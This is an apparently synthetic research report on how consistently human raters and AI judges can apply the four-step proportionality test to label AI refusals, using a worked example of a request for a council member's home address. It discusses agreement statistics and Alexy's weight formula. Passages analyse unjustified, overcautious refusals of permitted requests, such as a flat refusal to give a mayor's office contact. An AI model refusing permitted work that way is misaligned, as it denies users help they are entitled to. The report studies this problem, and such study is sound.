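# Consistency of human raters and AI judges applying multi-step proportionality tests

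## The four-step test and the labels it would produce

The proportionality test is a sequence of four questions that courts use to decide whether a government may limit a right. When a city limits freedom of assembly by banning a march, for example, a judge applying the test asks what the ban is for, whether it helps, whether something milder would have worked as well, and whether the gain is worth the loss. Prussian administrative courts developed the test in the late nineteenth century as a check on the police, and Germany's Constitutional Court brought it into constitutional law in the 1950s (Grimm, 2007, *Proportionality in Canadian and German Constitutional Jurisprudence*). By the end of the 1990s, nearly every effective system of constitutional justice had adopted it, with the United States a partial exception (Stone Sweet and Mathews, 2008, *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism*).

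An AI assistant that declines a request also restricts someone, often to protect someone else. The same four questions could therefore sort refusals into justified and unjustified, and developers could train assistants on these labels. That is only worth doing if the labels are reasonably stable, meaning that two people who apply the test to the same refusal agree most of the time, and that one person who repeats it days later reaches the same answer.

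### What a court asks at each step

British courts take their wording of the test from *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury*, a 2013 case about a government order that cut an Iranian bank off from British finance. The UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) quotes Lord Reed's wording of the four questions from that case.

At the legitimate aim step, the court asks whether the measure's objective is important enough to justify limiting a right. At the suitability step, it asks whether the measure is rationally connected to that objective. *Section 1*, the Department of Justice Canada's guide to the limitation clause in the Canadian Charter of Rights, explains that a government need only show it is reasonable to suppose that limiting the right may further the objective. Few laws fail this step. One that did, cited by Grimm, was a German hunting law that required falconers to pass a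 shooting test.

At the necessity step, the court asks whether a less restrictive measure would have achieved the objective equally well. At the balancing step, it weighs the severity of the measure's effects on the people concerned against the importance of the objective, counting that importance only to the extent that the measure advances the objective. A measure that fails suitability or necessity is already disproportionate, so the court does not go on to balancing.

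*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), an experiment on how legal experts judge proportionality, treats suitability and necessity as mainly factual steps, and legitimate aim and balancing as mainly evaluative ones. Evidence can settle, at least in principle, whether a curfew reduces burglary, but not whether the reduction justifies keeping everyone at home in the evening. If that division holds, answers should be more consistent on the factual steps.

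It holds only roughly. The words "equally well" bring value judgements into the necessity step. Lord Reed asked whether a less intrusive measure was available "without unacceptably compromising" the objective. The restatement of the *Bank Mellat* questions in the UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court upholds sanctions on Eugene Shvidler and Dalston Projects* (2025) leaves out "unacceptably". A milder measure that achieves ninety per cent of the objective is not an alternative under this stricter wording, but may well be one under Lord Reed's. No evidence could show how much loss is acceptable. Canadian courts allow the government still more room, since it only has to show that its measure falls within a range of reasonable options.

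Courts also disagree about how many steps there are. Stone Sweet and Mathews note that the courts of the European Union, the European Convention on Human Rights and the World Trade Organization normally leave out the legitimate-aim step. German judges treat legitimate aim as a preliminary matter. They accept any purpose that the constitution does not forbid, and consider its importance later, at the balancing step. Canadian judges ask at the outset whether the objective is "pressing and substantial". The European Court of Human Rights works in what Lord Reed called a relatively broad-brush way, and tends to merge the necessity and balancing steps. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) likewise covers both steps in a single item of its instructions for taking a language model through that court's free-expression cases.

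These variations affect the step at which a measure fails. Grimm found that most Canadian laws that fail do so at necessity, whereas in Germany the vast majority fail at balancing. The Department of Justice Canada counts one case in which the country's Supreme Court passed a measure on every other step and struck it down at balancing. A German and a Canadian judge could therefore reject the same law for different reasons. If raters are to record an answer at each step, and not just an overall verdict, one version has to be chosen and written down before they start. From here on, this report uses the version with all four steps, kept separate, and the strict reading of necessity.

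### How a preference label trains a model

A preference label records which of two AI responses to the same request was judged better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters create these labels by reading both responses and picking one, usually under written instructions. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that it intended its new document on model behaviour to serve as guidelines for the researchers and trainers who do this work.

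A language model can also pick the better response. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic. Developers write a list of principles. A model first learns from its own responses after they have been criticized and revised under those principles. It then generates pairs of responses. An AI judge, which may be the same model or a separate one, decides which response in each pair better follows a principle drawn at random from the list.

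Human and AI labels can then train the assistant in much the same way. A reward model learns to give each response a number, r, that predicts the labels. The usual assumption, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring response X to response Y depends only on the difference between their numbers:

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(X) − r(Y))))

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that its responses earn higher numbers.

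Some of the written guidance behind such training already resembles a proportionality test. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes rubrics meant to help models make consistent choices in grey areas. The rubric on side effects includes keeping actions proportionate to the objective and favouring reversible approaches. But models are meant to weigh these considerations together, in no fixed order and with no step at which the inquiry stops.

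### One request, three responses

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a named council member's home address and daily routine, in order to hold a protest. Response A refuses outright. Response B withholds the address and the routine but gives the office contact, the dates of public meetings and the rules for lawful protest. Response C gives everything the user asked for.

To apply the test, a rater treats the refusal as the restriction and the user's access to information as the interest it restricts. The aim of the refusal is to protect the council member's privacy and safety. The test fits this case only loosely, because courts built it for governments and constitutional rights, and it is far from clear that anybody has a right to an answer from a chatbot. Applying it this way also favors disclosure. In Canadian law, whoever wants to limit a right has to justify the limit, so a rater who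 keeps that rule and cannot decide must mark the refusal as unjustified. A rater who started from the council member's privacy and required a justification for disclosure might mark the refusal as justified.

Protecting someone from unwanted visitors at home is a legitimate aim, and A plausibly serves it by withholding the address. But B withholds the same address and routine, so it protects the council member as well as A does while leaving the user with much more. A therefore fails at necessity, and B gets the label. The rater never has to weigh privacy against protest. Someone might object that a hostile person could use the dates of public meetings to find the council member, in which case B protects slightly less than A. That disagreement is about facts and is fairly tractable, since councils publish those dates so that people will attend.

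Choosing between B and C is harder. C is less restrictive, but it gives up the protection, so it cannot count as a milder way of achieving the same aim. If no other response would protect as well while restricting less, B passes necessity and only balancing remains. Balancing weighs the user's loss against the risk to the council member and anyone else in the house. That loss may matter because a protest outside a home can have a force that one outside an office lacks. Some philosophers doubt that such values can be weighed on a common scale, but most raters would probably choose B here, partly because a daily routine is more useful for following someone than for protesting. If the user had asked instead for the address of a shop the council member owns, the answer would be much less obvious.

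The example also shows why a verdict from the test doesn't settle the preference label. The test gives a yes or no on one restriction, whereas the label ranks two responses, and both might pass or both might fail. The necessity step causes the most trouble. The American judge Harry Blackmun, whom Lord Reed quoted, remarked that only an unimaginative judge could fail to think of something a little less drastic in almost any situation. A rater could likewise think of a response D, which is B plus the phone number of the office that issues march permits. D is less restrictive than B and protects just as well, so B fails at necessity, as A does, even though B is plainly better than A.

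A failure at necessity would also not be a reason to prefer C, because it shows only that B is worse than D, and D is not on offer. If B fails at suitability, say because the address is already on the council's website and withholding it achieves nothing, then C is better. C is also better if B fails at balancing, because the rater has then found that the user loses more than the council member gains. The simplest fix is to tell raters to consider only the two responses in front of them as alternatives, and to record which step decided the matter.

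The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) contains a close parallel, in which a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email. The approved response gives the office's details, and OpenAI marks a flat refusal on privacy grounds as a violation. When the user asks for the mayor's personal mobile number instead, the approved response declines and offers the office contact again. These judgments match the ranking of B over A and B over C. However, B ranks over C here because a rule forbids the assistant to give out private information, even if it is available online. OpenAI therefore did most of the weighing when it wrote the rule. Raters still have to decide what counts as private, which OpenAI says depends partly on context, but they need not balance the value of a protest with the privacy of a home address each time.

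### Three kinds of consistency

Consistency could mean that the same rater gives the same label twice, that different raters give the same label, or that different AI models do. A labelling scheme can be consistent in any one of these ways without the others.

A rater who compares B with C in March and again in June may choose differently, even with no new facts and no change of principle. This inconsistency affects how to read every other figure. Suppose two raters hold identical views, but each records the opposite of what they think one time in ten. Their labels will match in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. Without a repeat measurement, an outsider could easily mistake the other 18% for a clash of values.

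Different raters can also conflict because they really do see the case differently. In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), the UK Supreme Court considered whether the British government had acted proportionately when it froze the assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The five justices had the same evidence and the same four questions, and all accepted the aim. Four found the freeze proportionate. According to the court's press summary, Lord Leggatt found neither a rational connection nor a fair balance. Disagreement over balancing is expected, but the disagreement over rational connection, also called suitability, is a reason not to assume that raters will agree on the factual steps.

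Instructions given to AI models may be ambiguous. He and colleagues give the example of the rule "minimize harm", which a model could take to cover only physical harm, or emotional and reputational harm as well. On the narrow reading, only the chance of an assault counts against C, while on the broad one, a family's distress at finding a crowd outside the door counts too. Two AI judges might use different readings, and a single judge might switch readings between cases.

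All three are forms of reliability, which is how closely repeated or independent judgements of the same case agree. Reliability is separate from validity, which is how well a judgement captures what it is meant to capture. Raters who always prefer A to B because refusing feels safe would agree perfectly, but they would all be wrong under the necessity step. Raw agreement can also mislead because raters who use one label most of the time will often match by chance. Statistics such as kappa and alpha correct for this.

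Inconsistent labels weaken what the assistant learns. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two responses' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If raters prefer B to A in 95% of labels, the fitted gap is about 2.9. If the labels on B against C split 60 to 40, it is about 0.4, and at 50 to 50 it is zero. Training then gives the assistant almost no guidance on that pair, and an incidental feature such as length may decide the result. He and colleagues warn that this can make behaviour inconsistent or unstable even while the written rules stay fixed. One user would get the office contact and the next a flat refusal. OpenAI expects ambiguity to do more harm as models become more capable and act more on their own.

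More labels do not necessarily help. A 60–40 split may come from raters who all find the case close and waver, or from two camps, one that always puts privacy first and one that always puts protest first. Clearer instructions might make the wavering raters more consistent, but they would do little for the two camps, whose average is a position nobody holds. A reward model trained only on the pooled labels would fit the same gap of 0.4 in both situations, so its output could not be used to distinguish them.

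## How to measure agreement on a judgement made in steps

The simplest check on a labelling scheme is to have two raters label the same refusals and calculate the share of labels that match. This share, called raw agreement, depends heavily on how common each label is. Two raters who each mark 95% of refusals as justified, without reading any of them, will match in 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of cases. Two careful raters with the same label frequencies who matched in 90% of cases would agree slightly less often than expected by chance.

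### Kappa and alpha

Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two raters, rescales raw agreement so that luck scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1:

κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Ao is the raw agreement. Ae is the agreement the raters would reach if each kept their own label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is negative when Ao is lower than Ae.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. For each case, it measures the share of rater pairs whose labels match, so a two-to-one split among three raters counts as one matching pair in three. It averages this share over all cases and calculates chance agreement from the pooled labels. Every case must have the same number of labels, but different people may label different cases.

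Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Do / De

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected if all the raters' labels were pooled and assigned to cases at random. The analyst chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts, which makes alpha suitable for ordered scales. Suppose raters answer the balancing step on a five-point scale, from "the user loses far less than the council member gains" to "far more". Unweighted kappa treats a one-point difference the same as a four-point one, whereas alpha can give it less weight. Alpha can also be calculated when ratings are missing, using whatever labels each case has and dropping cases with only one. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example with four raters and twelve items, in which seven of the 48 ratings are missing.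 Alpha is 0.743 if the five possible values are treated as unordered categories and 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, because most of the disagreements are between neighbouring values.

A rater who stops at the first failed step, as courts do, never answers the balancing question for a refusal they judged to fail at necessity. Because of these missing ratings, alpha would measure agreement on balancing only among refusals that at least two raters had passed on every earlier step, and those are probably not typical. While testing a scheme, it is safer to have raters answer all four questions every time.

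For two raters with unordered labels and none missing, alpha is only roughly equivalent to Cohen's kappa, although James (2026) calls them equivalent in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among these measures. Artstein and Poesio explain in their 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, that alpha uses pooled label frequencies to estimate chance agreement, while kappa uses each rater's own. The difference matters when one rater is stricter. Suppose a lenient rater passes 80 refusals out of 100, and a strict rater passes 40 of those 80 and no others. They match in 60 cases. Kappa is 0.29 but alpha is only 0.17, because kappa's estimate of chance agreement accounts for the difference in strictness. In a large labelling project, each refusal often goes to just one rater, so its label depends on which rater gets it. Artstein and Poesio recommend alpha and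 similar coefficients for this situation.

### When one label is much more common

Suppose two raters label 100 refusals. They agree that 90 are justified and 2 are unjustified, and they disagree on the other 8, with each rater marking four of those as justified. Raw agreement is 0.92. Each rater marks 94% of refusals as justified, so chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, and kappa is about 0.29. If they instead agree that 46 are justified and 46 are unjustified, and split the other 8 the same way, raw agreement is still 0.92, but chance agreement drops to 0.5 and kappa rises to 0.84.

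This is the prevalence problem, and it is common in work on AI. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms discussed on social media, kappa was 0.000 on subsets where one annotator used only the most common label. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, one item had a kappa of −0.11 although the ratings matched exactly 78.6% of the time. A study of European Court of Human Rights cases had raw agreement of 97% but a kappa of 0.14.

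Some researchers respond by leaving kappa out. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of financial guidance from language models, gives a prevalence-adjusted kappa known as PABAK, which is (k × Ao − 1) / (k − 1) for k possible labels. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) adds raw agreement and AC1, a coefficient whose chance figure becomes small when one label dominates. The two imaginary samples come out as follows:

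| Measure | 90 and 2 joint labels | 46 and 46 joint labels |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| PABAK | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Agreement on "unjustified" | 0.33 | 0.92 |

The last row gives the share of refusals marked as unjustified by one rater that the other rater marked the same way. Artstein and Poesio defend the low kappa because reliable raters can tell the categories apart, and when one category is rare, the evidence for that is whether they agree on the rare cases. They show that kappa is then close to the figure in the last row. PABAK does not show whether raters agree on the rare cases. It would also rise from 0.84 to 0.88 if a third label that nobody uses, such as "cannot tell", were added, a problem Artstein and Poesio point out in an older coefficient with the same formula.

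The lower kappa, 0.29, seems more useful for labelling refusals, because much of the purpose is to find the unjustified ones, and these raters agreed on only a third of them. But a kappa based on so few cases is unstable. If one rater changed one label, it could fall to 0.13 or rise to 0.42. In the even sample, losing one match would lower kappa only from 0.84 to 0.82.

A single coefficient is therefore not enough. A developer should publish the counts behind the coefficient, the raw agreement, alpha or kappa with a confidence interval, and the agreement on each label separately. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa for each pair of judges, and raw agreement, partly because almost every answer to its question about refusal was "no" in some settings. A bigger sample also helps, but it may have to be very large. By Krippendorff's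 rule of thumb, as Artstein and Poesio report it, each label should be common enough to produce five matches by chance, which takes 20 cases if the labels are split evenly but about 1,400 if only 6% are unjustified. A developer can get by with fewer cases by deliberately adding refusals that look unjustified to the sample, but should say so, because the resulting kappa will not describe ordinary traffic.

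Each step also needs its own agreement figures. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) examined how 55 papers on evaluating AI agents reported agreement, and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected figure. Three language models then repeated the coding. Alpha among the four raters was 0.834 on which coefficient a paper had reported, but 0.536 on whether that coefficient suited the study's design. The same raters, reading the same papers, agreed far better when they could find the answer in the text than when they had to judge it. Agreement on a factual step and on an evaluative step may well differ by as much.

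### Whether any cut-off is justified

In the best-known scale for interpreting kappa, published in 1977, Landis and Koch call agreement moderate from 0.41 to 0.60, substantial from 0.61 to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. Researchers who label text more often aim for 0.8, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio trace these two thresholds to Krippendorff, who was "highly tentative and cautious" about 0.67 and later called 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

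Recent papers also disagree about how much agreement is enough. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results* (2025) treats 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement, but adds in a footnote that many texts require 0.80. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) set 0.8 as the pass mark for an AI judge's agreement with one author's labels. Caban rejects the Landis–Koch scale for AI evaluation and proposes an alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for decisions about deployment. It is sensible to require more agreement when more is at stake, but there is no mathematical reason to choose 0.70 over 0.75.

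The prevalence problem makes any fixed cut-off hard to defend. With the same eight disagreements in 100 cases, the raters above have "fair" agreement in one sample and "almost perfect" agreement in the other. Switching coefficients does not solve this problem. *RupeeBias* applies the Landis–Koch terms to PABAK, and by that method agreement would also be "almost perfect" for the raters who agreed on a third of the unjustified refusals.

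A high coefficient doesn't guarantee good training data. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which a model learned successfully from very noisy labels, as long as the disagreements followed no pattern. When the disagreements followed a pattern, even highly reproducible labels caused problems. Ten raters who each make random mistakes may therefore harm training less than nine careful raters and a tenth who always sides with privacy.

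*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, an extract from a statistics text, notes that what counts as good agreement depends on what the assessment is for. Two comparisons would be more informative here than a label such as "good". The first is between how often raters match each other and how often they match their own earlier labels, since raters who match themselves 82% of the time are unlikely to match each other 95% of the time. The second is between raters who use the four-step test and raters who skip the steps and record only whether the refusal seems justified. If those who use the test don't agree more than those who skip it, a kappa of 0.7 is weak evidence in the test's favour.

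### Disagreement on a single case

Kappa and alpha describe a whole sample. Finding the particular refusals that divide raters takes a measure for each case. He and colleagues use Shannon entropy, which they calculate from the verdicts of a panel of five language models:

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of the panel that gave verdict y, and the sum runs over the possible verdicts. With two verdicts and logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 for a unanimous panel, 0.72 for a four-to-one split and 0.97 for a three-to-two split. He et al. average these values over many scenarios to see whether guidance on how to read a rule makes the panel more consistent.

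Entropy includes no correction for chance, so a panel that passes everything scores zero throughout. It also ignores the order of the points on a scale. But if each judge labels the case many times, entropy can separate disagreement between judges from inconsistency within each judge. Suppose the pooled labels split 60 to 40, giving an entropy of 0.97. If every judge also splits 60 to 40 over repeated attempts, each judge's own entropy is also 0.97, and none of the pooled entropy comes from differences between judges. If three judges always pass the refusal and two always fail it, each judge's own entropy is zero, and the whole 0.97 comes from differences between them.

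Some questions require a numerical answer, such as how many in every 1,000 people requesting a council member's address would have to be dangerous to justify withholding it. Suppose nine raters answer 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500. The mean is 77, mostly because of one rater's answer. The median (10) and the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile (5 to 50) are more informative. Even the middle half of the raters differ by up to a factor of ten, although all nine might choose the same response in an ordinary case.

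### How four steps combine into one verdict

A refusal is justified only if it passes all four steps, so a single error can reverse the verdict. Suppose each of two raters passes each step with probability 0.9, independently of the other rater and of the other steps. They agree on a given step with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Each finds the refusal justified with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%, so they agree on the verdict only about 55% of the time.

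The same rule can also make raters agree almost all the time. Suppose an assistant refuses for no discernible reason, and each rater fails the refusal at the legitimate aim step with probability 0.98. Both will fail it there more than 96% of the time, and they then agree on the verdict whatever they think about the other three steps.

In general, if each rater passes a refusal with probability q, two independent raters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This is lowest, at 50%, when q is one half. Each added step reduces q, which lowers agreement as q falls towards one half and raises it as q falls further. Caban offers a simpler multiplication as a heuristic for whole AI evaluations, in which stages that preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal leave 42% of it. This would be a poor guide to agreement on a verdict, because adding steps can either raise or lower that agreement.

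The calculation so far has an artificial feature, which is that the raters only ever match by luck. Kappa is zero on each step and on the verdict, so the fall from 82% to 55% is a fall in raw agreement alone. A more realistic version gives each step a right answer, which each rater misses one time in ten:

| The refusal really | One rater passes it | Two raters match on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
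| passes all four steps | 66% | 55% |
| fails one step | 7% | 86% |
| fails two steps | 0.8% | 98% |

The raters are equally careful in every row, but they disagree mostly about justified refusals, and each wrongly rejects a third of these. Labels made this way would push an assistant towards answering requests it should decline.

Chance-corrected agreement also falls. If half the refusals truly pass every step and half fail only at necessity, kappa is 0.64 on the necessity step but 0.37 on the verdict, because the other three steps add only rater errors. Few laws fail at suitability, and if the same is true of refusals, a suitability question will mostly add noise unless raters answer it very accurately.

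Real raters probably do better than this on the verdict, because their answers to the four questions are unlikely to be independent. A rater who finds a refusal silly may fail it at every step. In the extreme case, where each rater gives the same answer at all four steps, agreement on the verdict stays at 82%. But the four answers then record a single impression, so the separate steps add no information. Raters can also agree on the verdict but disagree about which step the refusal failed, so a developer needs to measure agreement on the deciding step as well.

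### Sensitivity, robustness and validity

Kappa cannot detect when two raters approve every refusal regardless of the facts, because raw agreement and chance agreement are then both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. Detecting this requires changing the facts of a case and checking whether the labels change.

Sensitivity is how often a label changes when a relevant fact changes, and robustness is how often it stays the same when only irrelevant details change. A rater who always gives the same label is perfectly robust and completely insensitive, while one who changes the label at every edit is the reverse, so neither score is informative on its own. Averaging them doesn't help, because both of these useless raters would get 0.5. A study of judgements about acceptable civilian casualties in war checked sensitivity, robustness and convergence between people.

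AI judges can be robust to changes that shouldn't affect a verdict but insensitive to changes that should. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI judges on whether scientific claims went further than the evidence. The researchers edited each claim slightly. Some edits changed only the formatting, word order or tone, while others made the claim broader or more confident. With each judge's cut-off set so that it was at least 90% robust, average robustness was 0.945 but average sensitivity was 0.319, meaning that the judges missed about two thirds of the changes that should have altered the verdict. They were especially poor at noticing a deleted hedge, which changed the verdict only 21% of the time. This matters for refusals, because the right decision can depend on whether a response "might" or "will" help someone follow a council member home.

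A similar test for refusals could start from the request for the council member's address. Adding that the address is already on the council's website should change the rater's answer at the suitability step. Changing the council member's name or the order of the two responses should not change any answers. Scoring each step is better than scoring the verdict, because a refusal that already fails at necessity remains unjustified even if the danger considered at the balancing step doubles. A rater who noticed the greater danger would still give the same verdict, and so would wrongly appear insensitive to it.

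People also disagree about which facts are relevant. Chen and colleagues had three human annotators decide, and dropped two kinds of supposedly harmless edit because the annotators did not agree enough about them. One was extra descriptive detail, on which they agreed only 40% of the time. For refusals, raters would probably disagree about the cause behind the protest. Some would consider it irrelevant, and others would think it matters because a protest against a parking charge does not need anyone's home address.

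Validity needs its own evidence, which James advises researchers to report separately, for example by comparing labels with an external reference. The factual steps often have such a reference, since anyone can look up whether an address is public. It is much harder to choose one for the balancing step, because an expert's answer would also depend on how that expert weighed the considerations.

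## Whether the balancing step has an answer raters could share

An expert's label can serve as a reference for the balancing step only if that step has a correct answer. Some legal philosophers defend a formula for working out the answer, while others doubt that the question makes sense. Veel, in *Incommensurability, Proportionality, and Rational Legal Decision-Making*, cites the American judge Antonin Scalia, who compared this kind of balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". If Scalia is right, the choice between B, which withholds the council member's address and routine, and C, which hands them over, may have no correct label.

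### Alexy's weight formula

In *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), the legal philosopher Robert Alexy starts from a rule he calls the Law of Balancing: the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. A judge who follows this rule first asks how badly the measure interferes with the right, then how important the competing interest is, and finally whether that importance justifies the interference.

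The weight formula turns the final comparison into a division. Alexy, in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, defines it in words that amount to this:

W₁,₂ = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

The measure restricts principle 1 and serves principle 2. When the measure is a refusal, principle 1 is the user's access to information and principle 2 is the council member's privacy and safety.

I₁, the intensity of interference, is how badly the refusal sets back the user's interest. I₂ is how badly the council member's interest would suffer if the assistant did not refuse. W₁ and W₂ are the abstract weights of the two principles, which do not depend on the circumstances of the case. The right to life, for example, has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes. In *Abstract Weight Revisited*, García-Yzaguirre describes abstract weight as a priority between principles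 that other considerations can defeat. Many constitutional principles have equal abstract weights, which cancel out. R₁ and R₂ are the reliability of the factual premises on each side, such as the assumption that somebody would turn up at the house.

If the result is above 1, the user's interest takes precedence and the refusal fails the test. If it is below 1, the refusal passes. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate.

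Alexy grades interference as light, moderate or serious, and assigns these the values 1, 2 and 4. He thinks nobody could work with a continuous scale in legal argument. The values double so that a right's strength increases faster as the interference gets worse, which is his answer to the complaint that balancing leaves rights too weak.

A German case about the satirical magazine *Titanic* shows how the scale is applied. The magazine called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court in Düsseldorf ordered it to pay him DM 12,000 in damages. Germany's Constitutional Court treated the damages as a serious interference with freedom of expression. The Court read "born Murderer" as part of a running joke about surnames at birth, which made the harm to the officer moderate at most, so damages for that insult were disproportionate. It considered "cripple"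 a serious humiliation. Because the interferences on both sides were serious, the scale produced a stalemate, and the Court let this part of the award stand.

Alexy concedes that the grade for "born Murderer" is debatable. If the Court had graded that insult as serious too, the magazine would have lost on both counts. Whether the Court graded it as moderate or light made no difference to the outcome.

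### B and C on the three-grade scale

The same arithmetic applies to the council member's address. Suppose the abstract weights are equal and the facts on both sides are equally reliable, so the ratio depends only on the two grades of interference. One rater grades the user's loss under B as moderate, since a protest at the office is still possible, and the danger to the council member as serious. The ratio is 2/4 = 0.5, so B passes and is the better response. A second rater agrees about the danger but grades the user's loss as serious, thinking a protest loses most of its force away from the house. The ratio is then 4/4 = 1, a tie. A third rater agrees with the second about the protest but grades the danger as moderate. The ratio is then 4/2 = 2, and C wins.

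The full set of results is small enough to list:

| User's loss under B | Light danger | Moderate danger | Serious danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | tie (1) | B (0.5) | B (0.25) |
| Moderate | C (2) | tie (1) | B (0.5) |
| Serious | C (4) | C (2) | tie (1) |

Three of the nine pairs are ties, so how raters handle ties matters. Alexy says that in a tie the state may either adopt the measure or not. Martin Borowski's *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* likewise treats the interference as not disproportionate when neither side outweighs the other. Under this rule, a refusal is justified when the two sides tie, but a rater who keeps the Canadian burden of proof might mark it as unjustified. And if a tie means the assistant may either withhold the address or give it, raters have no basis for preferring B to C.

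The rule for handling ties can change agreement more than any improvement in the raters. Suppose every rater usually rates the loss as moderate and the danger as serious, but one time in five rates the loss as serious and, independently, one time in five rates the danger as moderate. B then wins 64% of the time, ties 32% and loses 4%. If a tie counts as a pass, two raters agree on whether B is justified 92% of the time. If a tie counts as a failure, they agree only 54% of the time. For a case that leans equally far towards C, the two figures swap.

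More grades would produce fewer ties but give raters more chances to differ by a grade. With five grades, only five of the 25 possible pairs are ties. Alexy allows more than three grades, as long as there are not too many.

Any three rising numbers would give the same winners and ties in the table as 1, 2 and 4. The choice of numbers starts to matter when the other terms are included. Suppose the loss is moderate and certain, while the danger is serious but rests on a premise with a reliability of one half. On Alexy's scale the ratio is 2/(4 × 0.5) = 1, a tie. If the grades had the values 1, 2 and 3 instead, the ratio would be 2/(3 × 0.5) ≈ 1.33, and C would win even though no rater had changed a grade. Ranking things as light, moderate or serious doesn't show how far apart the grades are, so whoever picks the numbers decides such cases.

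Abstract weight can hide a disagreement in a similar way. Two raters may both grade the loss and the danger as serious, but one gives personal safety twice the abstract weight of protest and gets 4/(4 × 2) = 0.5. If a scheme recorded only the grades, readers could not tell why the two raters reached different answers.

Even the simple ratio relies on the large assumption that a serious loss to the user and a serious danger to the council member are equally serious.

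### The case against a common measure

Some critics attack the grades themselves. Jürgen Habermas wrote that weighing has no rational standards and takes place "arbitrarily or unreflectively", and Bernhard Schlink wrote that it comes down to subjective evaluations. Alexy replies that judges give reasons for their grades, as the Constitutional Court did when it explained why the word "cripple" humiliates. This reply seems fair but incomplete, because a judge could have equally strong reasons for calling the harm to the officer and the harm to the magazine serious without having any reason to think the two harms are equal.

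Stavros Tsakyrakis, a Greek constitutional scholar, objects to this in *Total Freedom*. He says that proportionality assumes conflicts of values are matters of intensity or degree, and that a common metric can measure both sides. He adds that the moral inquiry "takes the backseat", because judges ask how intensive or far-reaching a measure is instead of what is right.

Grégoire Webber goes further, claiming that "reason cannot determine the choice" between two schemes when each does better on some of the criteria (quoted in Möller 2012, *Proportionality*). He allows one exception. If one scheme has all the benefits of another and interferes less, reason favours it. His objection therefore does not apply to choosing B over A, which rests on necessity, but it applies fully to the choice between B and C.

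On this argument, a rater who says that B is better than C overall needs a common measure on which B ranks higher, but B offers more privacy while C gives more help to the protest. "Importance" may be only a name for whatever the rater decides, rather than a measure that applies to both. Francisco Urbina similarly argues that values of different kinds have no unifying property, just as being big does not make a house pretty. The rater must then simply choose. The choice may later feel as if the arguments had dictated it, which Webber, following the legal philosopher John Finnis, attributes to people's attachment to choices they have already made.

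In *Proportionality and Incommensurability* (2014), Timothy Endicott accepts that many cases have clear answers. One of his examples is a British rule that refused marriage visas unless both partners were at least 21. The rule was meant to deter forced marriages, but it also kept willing couples apart. It would clearly have been disproportionate if it had prevented hardly any forced marriages, and clearly proportionate if it had prevented a great many and inconvenienced almost nobody. Endicott thinks that in some cases between these extremes, neither verdict is definitely true, even for a judge who knows all the facts. Courts have to decide them anyway, and it can be good for the law to give judges that power.

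Endicott's version is the easiest to believe and the least damaging to a labelling scheme. It implies that only some requests for an address have a correct label, while Webber's version implies that almost none of the requests that reach the balancing step have one.

### Ranking without a unit

Much of the argument depends on the difference between incommensurability and incomparability, which are easy to confuse. Values are incommensurable when they have no common unit of measurement. Options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Ranking does not require a common unit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) illustrates with the side and diagonal of a square. The ancient Greeks, who did not recognize irrational numbers, had no unit that measured both exactly, but they could still see that the diagonal was longer.

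Scalia's comparison of a line's length with a rock's heaviness fails in a different way, because length and heaviness have no question in common. B and C do have one, namely which is the better response to this request. Critics can reply that a shared question does not guarantee a shared standard for answering it, and they have a point. Still, if "importance" means nothing in hard cases, it ought to mean nothing in easy ones too.

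A difference in kind between two values does not seem to prevent a shared answer. Germany's Constitutional Court considered a law that made tobacco companies print health warnings on their products. Warnings are a light burden on a business, and the health risks of smoking are great. The Court called the result "obvious", although freedom to trade and public health are about as different as privacy and protest. It only had to compare a modest burden with a large benefit, not rank freedom and health in general.

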